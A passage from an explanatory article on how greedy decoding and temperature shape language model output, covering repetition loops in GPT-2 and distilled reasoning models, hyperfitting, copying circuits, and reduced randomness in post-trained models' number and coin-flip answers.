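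Greedy decoding also can't leave a loop by chance, as sampling can. Suppose a looping sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.6 given the text so far. Greedy decoding will repeat the sentence, while sampling at temperature one has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of completing another copy. If the loop runs long enough for each probability to reach 0.99, sampling completes the next copy about 90% of the time and produces about nine more copies on average before leaving. Sampling can therefore get stuck for a while too, but it usually leaves the loop before the probabilities rise that high.

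Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when escape from a repetition loop becomes impossible. Greedy decoding stays in a loop as long as each looping token is even slightly more probable than any alternative. Nucleus sampling with a threshold p above one half must choose the looping token at a given position once that token's probability reaches p, because it discards every other token. Sampling without truncation leaves some chance of escape at every step, but that chance can shrink so fast that the loop might still go on forever.

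They then fed repeated passages to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With p = 0.9, the model had no way to break the loop during the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of the passages. Without truncation, it always had one. Truncated sampling can therefore add loops, so a test for decoding artefacts should compare greedy text with untruncated samples. However, these experiments forced the model into a loop, so they are weak evidence of how often it would enter one. With default sampling settings, Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its responses to prompts for prose and 16% of those to prompts for structured output such as lists and records.

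Many programs try to break loops by lowering the scores of tokens that would continue a repetition. DRY, a widely used penalty of this kind, lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points in Chen and Wang's tests. It also missed loops made of short lines, because its count of repeated tokens restarts at each line break.

### A text that ends with certainty, except under greedy decoding

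How much the model contributes to GPT-2's loops is debatable. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a decoder can produce endless text from a model that has no tendency to produce it.

A language model is called consistent if the probability that its text never ends is zero. A decoding method is consistent with respect to such a model if its output also has zero probability of never ending. Temperature-one sampling always meets this condition because it reproduces the model's own distribution.

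Consider a model with three tokens, whose probabilities are the same at every step:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| ha | 0.5 |
| ho | 0.3 |
| end of text | 0.2 |

The end token always has a probability of 0.2, so the probability that a temperature-one sample has not ended after n words is 0.8^n. That is about 11% after 10 words and 2 in 10 billion after 100. This probability tends to zero, so the model is consistent, and its texts contain four words on average. Greedy decoding writes "ha ha ha" forever because the end token never ranks first. Top-k sampling with k = 2 produces an endless random mixture of "ha" and "ho". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.75 does the same, since the probabilities of those two tokens add up to 0.8.

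Greedy decoding always returns the endless "ha ha ha", even though its probability under the model is exactly zero. This model doesn't favour repetition, since an earlier "ha" doesn't make the next one more likely.

Welleck and colleagues proved the general result with a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Its predictions depend on everything written so far. Every ordinary token gets a positive logit and the end token a negative one, so the end token always ranks last. But the network's internal values are bounded, which keeps the end token's probability above a fixed ξ > 0. The chance that a sample from the full distribution is still running after t tokens is therefore at most (1 − ξ)^t, which tends to zero. Any decoding method that always excludes the lowest-ranked token will run forever on this network.

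The theorem shows that such models exist, but it takes experiments to find out whether trained models behave like them. In experiments on Wikipedia sentences, Welleck and colleagues let two kinds of recurrent network write up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Greedy decoding reached the limit in 12.35% of cases with the simpler network and 1.53% with the other, while sampling at temperature one never did. For a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, 37.91% of greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. This is weaker evidence of endless text because the limit was lower and the test included no sampling.

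The researchers also redesigned the network so that the end token's probability can only rise as the text gets longer. All of GPT-2's greedy continuations then ended within the limit, but its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Ensuring that the text ends also doesn't prevent it from repeating itself beforehand.

### Repetition in the training data

The three-token model shows that greedy decoding can produce repetition on its own. In real models, repetition in the training data also contributes. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, divided each of five datasets into six parts according to how often word pairs recurred within a passage, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output, and the rate of repetition in the output was more than ten times the rate in the data.

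The parts could have differed in other ways, so Li and colleagues also changed the training. They hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism, which a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, so that the network couldn't learn to predict a phrase from its previous appearance. On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the share of duplicate word pairs in greedy output fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% in human text. Hiding the same number of random tokens lowered the share only to 38.33%.

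The intervention raised perplexity on human text from 21.98 to 28.26, which suggests that models learn to copy because it helps them predict text. For example, an article that has mentioned a general's overcoat will probably mention it again. When the researchers hid the earlier mention, words tied to an article's subject became noticeably less probable, while the probability of repeated grammatical words and set phrases hardly changed.

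Once a model is in a loop, repeating the text again may be the right prediction. Directly repeated sentences are rare in Wikitext-103, at 0.02%, but a web page where the same line has already appeared five times is probably a song, a log file or a faulty page, and a sixth copy is quite likely. A model could learn this accurately and almost never start such a page when sampling, but greedy decoding can lead it into the same kind of repetition from an ordinary news story.

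Some evidence suggests that the models also overestimate the probability of repetition. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their network on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that made each further copy less probable. Duplicate sentences in greedy output fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and perplexity on ordinary text improved slightly, from 25.68 to 24.33. If the network's original probabilities for repeated sentences had been accurate, lowering them should have made its predictions worse. However, the extra training may account for part of the improvement in perplexity.

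Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family of base models dropped sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then improved little. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, cut the share of duplicate word pairs from 47.79% to 15.08%. Fine-tuning it on instructions built from the more repetitive Wikipedia text raised the share to 54.10%. The two datasets differ in more than repetition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with hidden phrases.

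The training corpus alone doesn't determine the outcome either. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared models of similar size trained on the same corpus, the Pile. Zúñiga started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the likeliest next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starts, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. Larger versions of both models often produced a line break, but only Pythia then followed it with another. A two-token window is very different from normal use, and the models also differ in training details such as the order of the data.

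### Hyperfitting: worse predictions, better greedy text

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained finished base models 20 times over on the same 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the models predicted those passages almost perfectly. This is normally a mistake, because the model memorises its examples and predicts other text badly.

The models did predict other text badly, with Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on held-out passages rising from 13.1 to 103. But its greedy writing improved. Human judges compared its 256-token texts, which included a short human-written opening, with the originals and rated the model's continuation at least as good in 42.9% of cases. Before the extra training, the model scored 25.6% with greedy decoding and 38.5% with truncated sampling. The model was not simply reciting its examples. Fewer than 2% of the texts from hyperfitted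 models shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages, and blocking such runs made little difference to the ratings.

Hyperfitting changes which token ranks first, so its effect couldn't have come from a lower temperature, which never does that. In tests on the small model TinyLlama, *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the hyperfitted version's likeliest token differed from the original's 43% of the time. About one in eight of the tokens it chose had ranked below tenth in the original model. The share of duplicate word pairs in its output fell from about 60% to 14%.

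Greedy decoding therefore does not make repetition inevitable. The hyperfitted models also wrote better while matching human text much less closely, so good temperature-zero text does not imply an accurate learned distribution. Someone who judged these models by their greedy output alone would conclude that they had learned more about language, when they had become far worse by the measure they were originally trained on.

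Carlsson and colleagues also hyperfitted a model that generates images piece by piece. Before this extra training, the images it produced with greedy decoding contained repetitive patterns much like the loops in text. The researchers take this as strong evidence that repetition in natural language does not cause the loops. This shows that loops can arise without language, but images also contain plenty of repetition, such as stretches of sky, so the result doesn't rule out repetition in the training data as a cause.

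### The circuits that copy

Researchers have traced some of the copying to induction heads. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern seen before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains this with the sequence ABCAB. An earlier head first stores, at the position of C, that B came just before. When B appears again, the induction head finds that position and raises the probability of C. The same mechanism lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt, so removing it would do a lot of damage.

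Some individual neurons also help cause the repetition. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), "repetition neurons" in the middle layers tend to detect repeated patterns, while other such neurons near the output make the model more likely to copy them. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which switching off repetition neurons substantially reduced repetition.

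Loops that look the same can have different origins. Mahaut and Franzon (2025, *Repetitions are not all alike*) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 texts and decoded greedily, and 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. They then produced the same loops by putting the repeated phrase in the prompt twice. In Pythia-1.4B, the spontaneous loops had high probabilities from the first cycle, while the prompted ones started low and climbed. Some attention heads were active in only one of the two cases. Two heads contributed to both, but in the spontaneous loops they became fully active only after a couple of repetitions. Something other than copying may start the spontaneous loops, with the copying mechanism taking over once there is something to copy.

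These circuits don't depend on the temperature, because they shape the probabilities before the decoder chooses a token. GPT-2's samples rarely looped, even though they came from the same network as its greedy text. Newer models still have the problem. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate passages in 6.8% of texts that models wrote with almost no prompting, from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. Loops also occur in long chains of reasoning, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces them to the same kind of degeneration.

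## Reasoning models that loop at temperature zero

Looping became less common as language models grew and developers trained them to follow instructions. It returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. At temperature zero, some of them restate one fact or recheck one sum until they reach the length limit, and never give an answer. Many small reasoning models learned from solutions that a larger model wrote, so researchers can compare how often the two loop on the same problems, which they couldn't do with GPT-2. In the one family where they have made this comparison, the larger model loops much less. That suggests the small models learned imperfectly from their examples, and that greedy decoding turns the errors into loops.

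### How often the models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens for each of the 60 problems at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

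| Model | Source of its reasoning examples | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
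| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

Every model looped less as the temperature rose. The rates depend on how looping is defined. Requiring the string to appear 60 times lowers the rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 37% to 22%, but smaller models still loop more than larger ones in the same family. A looser rule, ten tokens repeated ten times, flags 49% of QwQ-32B's responses. The researchers read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

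Harder problems produced more loops, except in the Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy ones. Pipis and colleagues took the five problems from each of the four exam papers that a model solved most often at temperature 0.8 and the five it solved least often. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence saying that they would now write it out, and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

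The training examples also seem to matter. The ordinary assistant versions of Phi-4 and of one Qwen model barely looped, while reasoning models from the same families looped a lot. Worked reasoning contains a lot of restating, backtracking and starting again, so a model that imitates it learns many ways to return to an earlier point. The teacher does this too, and it is useful in moderation.

### Students that loop more than their teacher

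The OpenThinker3 models learned to reason through distillation, by imitating solutions written by QwQ-32B, so the relevant training distribution is the teacher's output. A student that had learned it perfectly would always rank the same token first as the teacher. Greedy decoding would then produce the same text from both, and the student would loop as often as the teacher, in about 4% of responses. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of the loops.

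The student probably trained on sampled solutions from the teacher, whereas the comparison uses the teacher's greedy output. This makes little difference, because neither temperature nor truncation changes which token ranks first. Discarding solutions that never reached an answer could matter more, if the developers did so, because the student would then have imitated a somewhat different distribution from the teacher's. But this would remove loops from the examples, so it can hardly explain why the student loops more.

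The argument is weaker for the distilled Qwen models because the tests didn't include their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Still, two students that had learned the same examples perfectly would loop equally often, and the smallest model had a looping rate of 76%, compared with 37% for the largest. At least one of them must have learned imperfectly, probably the smaller.

The loop rates don't measure the size of the errors, because greedy decoding can make a tiny error look large. To examine the probabilities directly, Pipis and colleagues took a problem on which OpenThinker3-1.5B had looped and had both models continue from the same point.

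The problem pairs the letters A to L at random into six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student correctly counted the possible pairings. It then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, and never stopped. The researchers cut its text where this final loop began and generated five greedy continuations from each model. All five of the student's looped, and none of the teacher's did. (The teacher's five runs produced two different texts, one of which missed a case and gave a wrong answer, so even greedy decoding was not fully reproducible.)

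They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at two temperatures and used GPT-5 to check whether each continuation contained at least one of the insights needed to solve the problem.

| Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The gap at temperature one is hard to attribute to decoding, since both models were sampling at the same setting. The student had learned to give the useful steps far too little probability. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 removed most of the student's chance of taking those steps but hardly changed the teacher's results. These results come from a single passage, chosen because the student got stuck there, so the gap is probably larger than at a typical point in a solution.

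### One easy step against several hard ones

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms to explain why imperfect learning would produce loops rather than other kinds of mistakes. The first, which they call risk aversion, requires a step that is hard to learn next to an easy one that leads backwards.

Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the beginning with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to imitate because it looks the same in every problem. The correct next step depends on the problem, and the student can't distinguish it from four other candidates. Each candidate is correct in one-fifth of problems, so the student's best prediction gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and going back a probability of 0.3. Going back is therefore the student's most likely action, even though the teacher usually takes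 the correct next step.

The general result follows from the way training scores a model. Let the easy action have probability p in the training distribution, and let n hard actions be equally common overall but indistinguishable to the student. If the student gives the easy action probability q_0 and the hard ones q_1 to q_n, its average loss is

−p log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log q_i

Minimising this while keeping the probabilities' sum at one gives q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n. The easy action therefore ranks first whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.3, this threshold is about 2.3, so confusion among only three candidates is enough. Similarly, an empty translation outranked thousands of good ones because the good ones had to share their probability.

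Applying the temperature formula to these numbers shows how often each model would go back:

| Temperature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At temperature one, the student restarts exactly as often as its teacher, but when it moves forward, it picks the wrong candidate four times in five. Lowering the temperature helps the teacher but harms the student. After each restart, the student reaches the same point, and if its probabilities there haven't changed, greedy decoding makes it restart again.

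A real Transformer's probabilities depend on everything it has written, so they could change after a few failed attempts. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small Transformers, with about 85 million parameters, on a puzzle adapted from earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. A start point leads to a junction, where five separate paths begin, each four steps long. The points are numbered randomly. The model receives a list of all the connections and the number of the goal, which is at the end of one path, and has to write a walk from the start to the goal. Every point except the junction has only one way forward, so the only hard decision is which path to take. At each point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

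With greedy decoding, the trained model mostly alternated between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. Sampling shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never went down a wrong path, so the model had no examples of switching to another path and kept returning to the one it had picked first.

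In another version, the training walks included exploration. At the junction, they took the correct path with probability 0.5, took one of the four other paths with a total probability of 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3. Greedy accuracy was close to zero, while sampling at temperature one reached the goal in about 72% of cases. The model could find the goal by trial and error, but greedy decoding prevented this.

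When each path had two steps instead of four, the same network learned to choose correctly nearly every time and greedy looping almost disappeared, which fits the lower loop rates on easy AIME problems. Shrinking the network brought the loops back. Under greedy decoding on these short paths, the 12-layer model never went back from the junction to the start, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. The small networks also overestimated the probability of jumping back. Averaged over walks, the 1-layer model gave the jump a probability of 0.53 at the junction, compared with 0.3 in the training data.

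### The same wrong turn on every attempt

The second mechanism doesn't need a hard decision. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. Each attempt visits six points and succeeds one time in five, so a walk should contain about 30 points on average.

The model learned this well, giving each path a probability within about 0.05 of the correct 0.2. When sampled at temperature one, its walks averaged 29.56 points, against 29.92 for the training walks, and it reached the goal about 99% of the time. Under greedy decoding, accuracy fell to 44.43%. The model kept going down the same one or two paths, and it took the most repeated path nearly 12 times per walk on average.

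Small errors cause this much trouble only if they persist. If the model's preferences changed at random between visits to the junction, greedy decoding would try a different path most times and soon find the goal. But the top-ranked option was the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits. The model copying paths it had seen itself take cannot fully explain this persistence, because the second-ranked option also stayed the same on 60.29% of visits, and greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option.

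Pipis and colleagues count this mechanism as an error in learning too, but here the decoding rule is more to blame. A perfect learner would give all five paths a probability of exactly 0.2, so greedy decoding would have to break the tie. If it always chose the same path, the perfect learner would loop too. In the first mechanism, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal at temperature zero.

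Changing the training data removed the problem. One variant of the training walks lowered the probability of choosing each already-tried path by 0.1 and divided the difference among the untried paths. The model trained on these walks never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal, because its most likely action was now a useful one.

The two mechanisms can also act together. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the student can distinguish a path from the others only after trying it and finding nothing at the end. It then gives that path its training probability of 0.125 and divides the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, or about 0.097 each. The failed path is now its most likely choice. Greedy accuracy in this version was 15.0%, compared with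 79.8% at temperature one.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on another AIME problem, which asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. It made an error about the sums of alternate digits, reached a contradiction and started over, repeating the same error several times in a row. When the researchers let both models continue from the first contradiction at temperature one, the teacher corrected the error in 48 of 50 samples and the student in 21.

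### Why a higher temperature is only a partial cure

Sampling breaks loops better when the learned probabilities are closer to correct. In the second mechanism they were nearly correct, and sampling brought the model's walks back to the accuracy and length of the training walks.

In the first mechanism they were badly wrong. With exploration, the model's walks at temperature one averaged 67.4 points, about 2.74 times the 24.6 that a perfect learner would average. Within the same length limit, a perfect learner would nearly always reach the goal, while the model reached it about 72% of the time. Most of the loops were gone, but the model still needed trial and error where its teacher did not. On AIME problems, the OpenThinker3 students likewise wrote longer solutions than QwQ-32B, even at temperatures where they rarely looped.

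A loop also becomes harder to leave the longer it runs. In both of the OpenThinker3 solutions described above, the probability of the likeliest token climbed towards one after the final loop began, much as it did when GPT-2 repeated itself. In the puzzle, Pipis and colleagues produced this effect by making one training walk in a thousand an endless loop between the start and the junction. An ordinary walk makes this round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and makes five in a row with probability 0.0004. That is less than the 0.001 share of looping examples, so after five round trips even a model that had learned the training data perfectly would predict that the loop continues. This part of the behaviour is therefore accurate learning from a few bad examples. At a temperature of 0.2, without exploration, the added examples raised the average number of returns to the start from about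 6 to 34 and halved the accuracy.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measures how persistent a loop is by its locking temperature, the temperature at which it has an even chance of surviving a given number of cycles. For example, a loop of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.99 against a single rival at 0.01, has about a 5% chance of surviving ten more cycles at temperature one and an 87% chance at 0.6. Its locking temperature for ten cycles is about 0.76. A temperature of 0.6 may therefore prevent many loops from starting but do little to end one that is already established.

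In the same paper's tests, a penalty of 1.2 on repeated tokens removed the loops but made 73% of the outputs incoherent. Reasoning needs some repetition because a solution has to keep using the same symbols and numbers. Pipis and colleagues would prefer to reduce the errors themselves, for example by adding short hints to a teacher model's solutions at the places a student model predicts badly.

### From the puzzle to real solutions

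In the puzzle, the researchers know every available action and its correct probability. In a real solution, one step can be worded in many ways, so they could only estimate how often a model made progress and couldn't list all its options or their probabilities. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that their two AIME examples are consistent with the mechanisms but don't capture everything that happened.

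The second example also contains a loop that neither mechanism fully explains. After getting past its contradiction, the student had to find sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all of them, then kept rechecking the same few without stopping. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, took over from that point with greedy decoding, it fell into the same loop in all five runs, although it had easily escaped from an earlier point in the solution. By the later point, the text had already gone in circles several times, which may have made repetition more likely. The teacher may also have errors from its own training. Either way, a model's tendency to loop depends on the text it has been given as well as on what it learned.

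There is little evidence on how reinforcement learning affects looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was trained with a small amount of reinforcement learning after distillation, looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning. Pipis and colleagues argue that the first mechanism could still apply to models trained mainly on rewards, because such training resembles imitating the best of a model's several attempts, and those may be hard to learn from. They haven't tested this.

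In the original puzzle experiments, an error left filler tokens visible during training, so the researchers retrained the affected models. Some details changed, including how strongly the looping examples reinforced a loop in the second mechanism, but both mechanisms still appeared. The error didn't affect the tests on AIME problems.

### What developers advise, and what others have measured

Several developers tell users to avoid low temperatures. DeepSeek recommends 0.6 for its R1 models, within a range of 0.5 to 0.7, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output, and gives the same advice for benchmarking. The instructions on Hugging Face's *QwQ 32B* page are to use 0.6 instead of greedy decoding, also to avoid endless repetition. For the thinking mode of Qwen3, a later model family, the Hugging Face page includes an instruction in capital letters not to use greedy decoding.

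Google's broader warning about looping in Gemini 3 covers every temperature below 1.0. Google says earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature, but it advises developers moving from Gemini 2.5 to delete any low setting they had chosen to get repeatable output. Google Cloud repeats the warning in its prompting guide.

This advice shows that developers consider the problem serious, but not how common the loops are. QwQ-32B's page carries a warning, yet the model looped in only 4% of its greedy responses in Pipis and colleagues' tests. At that rate, loops would still spoil two or three answers in a set of 60 problems.

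*A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports a benefit from sampling. A temperature of 0.6 greatly reduced repetition and improved the scores of both the new model and the one it was built on. The main experiments still used greedy decoding, to make them easier to reproduce and to avoid overstating the model's performance. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that models with long reasoning generally do better with sampling. However, scores from 16 or fewer responses per question could differ by more than 3 points between runs of the same model. With 64 responses, they varied by about 1 point.

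Greedy decoding can still give usable results on short problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave seven reasoning models and one ordinary model 160 questions about which of two explanations better fits a very short story. At temperature zero, all eight models wrote more on the questions that took people longer to answer. Three of the reasoning models also ran at their developers' recommended temperatures, 10 or 25 times per question. The correlation between average reasoning length and human response time rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-R1's increase was not statistically significant. Averaging many runs removes noise, so the higher temperature may explain only part of these increases.

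The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from Google's own models. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini 3 models to write programs that build 3D objects, such as a lobster or a bathroom sink. They tested each model on 212 objects, three times at each of five temperatures. For Pro and Flash, the two stronger models, results at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 were indistinguishable on every measure. With text prompts, for example, 69.2% of Pro's programs ran successfully at temperature zero and 69.3% at 1.0. All three models did worst at 2.0, the highest temperature available.

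On text prompts, Flash Lite, the smallest model, used about 4,000 reasoning tokens per object at temperature 0.7 and about 63,000 at temperature zero, which raised the price of a full run from $2.47 to $20.34. The higher average is close to the 65,536-token output limit, as expected if the model often looped, but Gao and colleagues don't report how much of the reasoning was repetition. Pro used fewer reasoning tokens at temperature zero than at 1.0. Google warns about complex mathematics and reasoning in particular, so Pro might still loop on harder problems than these.

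## Coin flips and random numbers

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so its output doesn't show how much more likely that token was than the others. Coin flips are a good way to study this because a one-word answer can't loop or stop too early. A model that always answers heads under greedy decoding may have given heads a probability of 51% or 99%. At 51%, the constant answer is a decoding artefact, because sampling would return tails about half the time, but at 99% it comes almost entirely from the learned distribution.

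Many assistants are closer to the 99% case. They return one favourite "random" number most of the time, even at high temperatures.

### Telling 51% from 99%

Greedy flips can't distinguish the 99% model from the 51% model, however many you take, because both models return heads every time. A single draw at temperature one helps only a little, since heads is just 1.9 times as likely from the 99% model. Twenty draws are nearly always enough. The 99% model produces twenty heads in a row 82% of the time, while the 51% model does so about once in 700,000 attempts. Telling 51% from an exactly fair 50% takes around 10,000 draws. If the software reports token probabilities, one query can show the difference without sampling.

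Near ties seem to be fairly uncommon, at least between arbitrary words. *FLIPS* (2026) had models write random sequences using only two given tokens and compared the tokens' probabilities at every step. The probabilities were nearly equal, leaving the choice to the sampler, in generally fewer than 25% of cases. The notable exception was the pair 0 and 1, and binary sequences are very common in training text. But these figures come from sequences, where a model can be confident about the next token because of what it has just written, even if it prefers neither token overall.

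A model's bias toward heads or tails can also depend on the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models' coin flips were nearly even in one language but collapsed onto one side in another. At temperature zero, each version of the prompt would give the same answer every time.

### Why so many models answer 7

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 until each had given 1,500 valid answers. They compared the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One version was Meta's assistant, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from a training recipe called Tulu. Tulu-SFT learned from example answers, Tulu-DPO from preferences between pairs of answers, and Tulu-Full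 from both plus reinforcement learning.

The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, although 7 was the most common. The post-trained versions favoured 7 much more strongly, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models, by a standard measure of distance.

At temperature zero, all ten models would probably have answered 7. The base models would then always give 7, though they only modestly prefer it when sampled, while Llama-Instruct's answers would be close to what sampling already gives.

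People also favour 7 when asked for a random number. A base model trained on human writing might therefore prefer 7 because it has learned its training distribution accurately, even though doing so violates the instruction to choose uniformly.

Asking for ten numbers in one answer makes the same models look more random than they are. Every model's overall frequencies became more even, but the post-trained versions avoided repeating numbers. Their most common result was ten different numbers, which independent draws would produce only 0.15% of the time. The base models most often had three repeats, as random sequences do. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) argues more generally that numbers written in a single response can't show whether a model can sample independently.

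West and Potts also had the models play games in which predictable players tend to lose. The models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, using untruncated sampling at temperature one. Their opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities before each round and played whatever beat the most likely move. In a hide-and-seek game, a similar program searched the most likely hiding place. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

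| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

With greedy decoding, the program could predict every move, so all of these models would score about −100 in both games and the large differences between them would disappear.

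### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring the variety back

If post-training had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, as a lower temperature does, a higher temperature would undo the change. West and Potts tested this on the 8-billion-parameter models by raising the temperature of each post-trained version, up to a maximum of 3, until its next-token distribution had at least as much entropy as the base model's. Even then, the numbers these versions generated were further from uniform than the base model's, because much of the extra probability had gone to tokens that weren't valid answers.

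For example, suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 90% and each of the other ten numbers 0.9%, and spreads the last 1% evenly over 50,000 irrelevant tokens. At a temperature of 2, every ratio between probabilities shrinks to its square root, so 7 is only 10 times as likely as each other number, instead of 100 times. But there are so many irrelevant tokens that their combined probability rises from 1% to 92%, and the output becomes nonsense before the numbers become equally likely.

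Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, tested six assistant models across a wider range of settings. He asked for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, in seven languages and at six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. He made 100 calls for each combination, 75,600 in total. When the prompt was in Spanish and the range was 1 to 5, Microsoft's Phi-4 answered only 3 or 4 at every temperature.

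The result at a temperature of 2 is the most informative. A number one-thousandth as likely as the most likely number at temperature 1 would be about one thirty-second as likely at temperature 2, and should appear roughly three times in 100 calls. So 1, 2 and 5 were probably very unlikely under Phi-4's learned distribution, unless the software truncated them before sampling. But the study included no base models, so its results can't show that post-training narrowed Phi-4's distribution.

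Other models did respond to temperature in some languages. Asked in Chinese for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini gave only one answer at a temperature of 0.1 but six different answers at 2.0. At a temperature of 2.0, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* therefore overstates the effect when it describes the distribution after post-training as the same at all temperatures. At 2.0, though, GPT-4o-mini also wrote gibberish after the number in roughly 10% to 15% of calls.

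### Which kind of training narrows the answers?

In 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 became a well-known example of this narrowing. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while OpenAI's older base model davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. OpenAI's documentation later showed that text-davinci-002 had been trained on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had given the top rating. It had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for giving answers that people prefer, though many users had blamed RLHF for the narrowing. The next version, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not concentrate its answers on 97.

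This counts against the idea that RLHF narrows a model more than other post-training does. There is also a theoretical argument against it, because RLHF's penalty for moving away from the base model limits how much variety RLHF can remove, and training on examples usually has no such penalty. On a handful of other prompts for random numbers, neither the base model nor the post-trained ones were consistently the most varied.

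Defenders of the original suspicion reply that a model's output can lose variety in ways that next-token probabilities don't show. OpenAI once overtrained a model to write positive text, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the opening. A story can reach a wedding through many different wordings, so the model could have plenty of options at each token and still always end there. Users also found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's.

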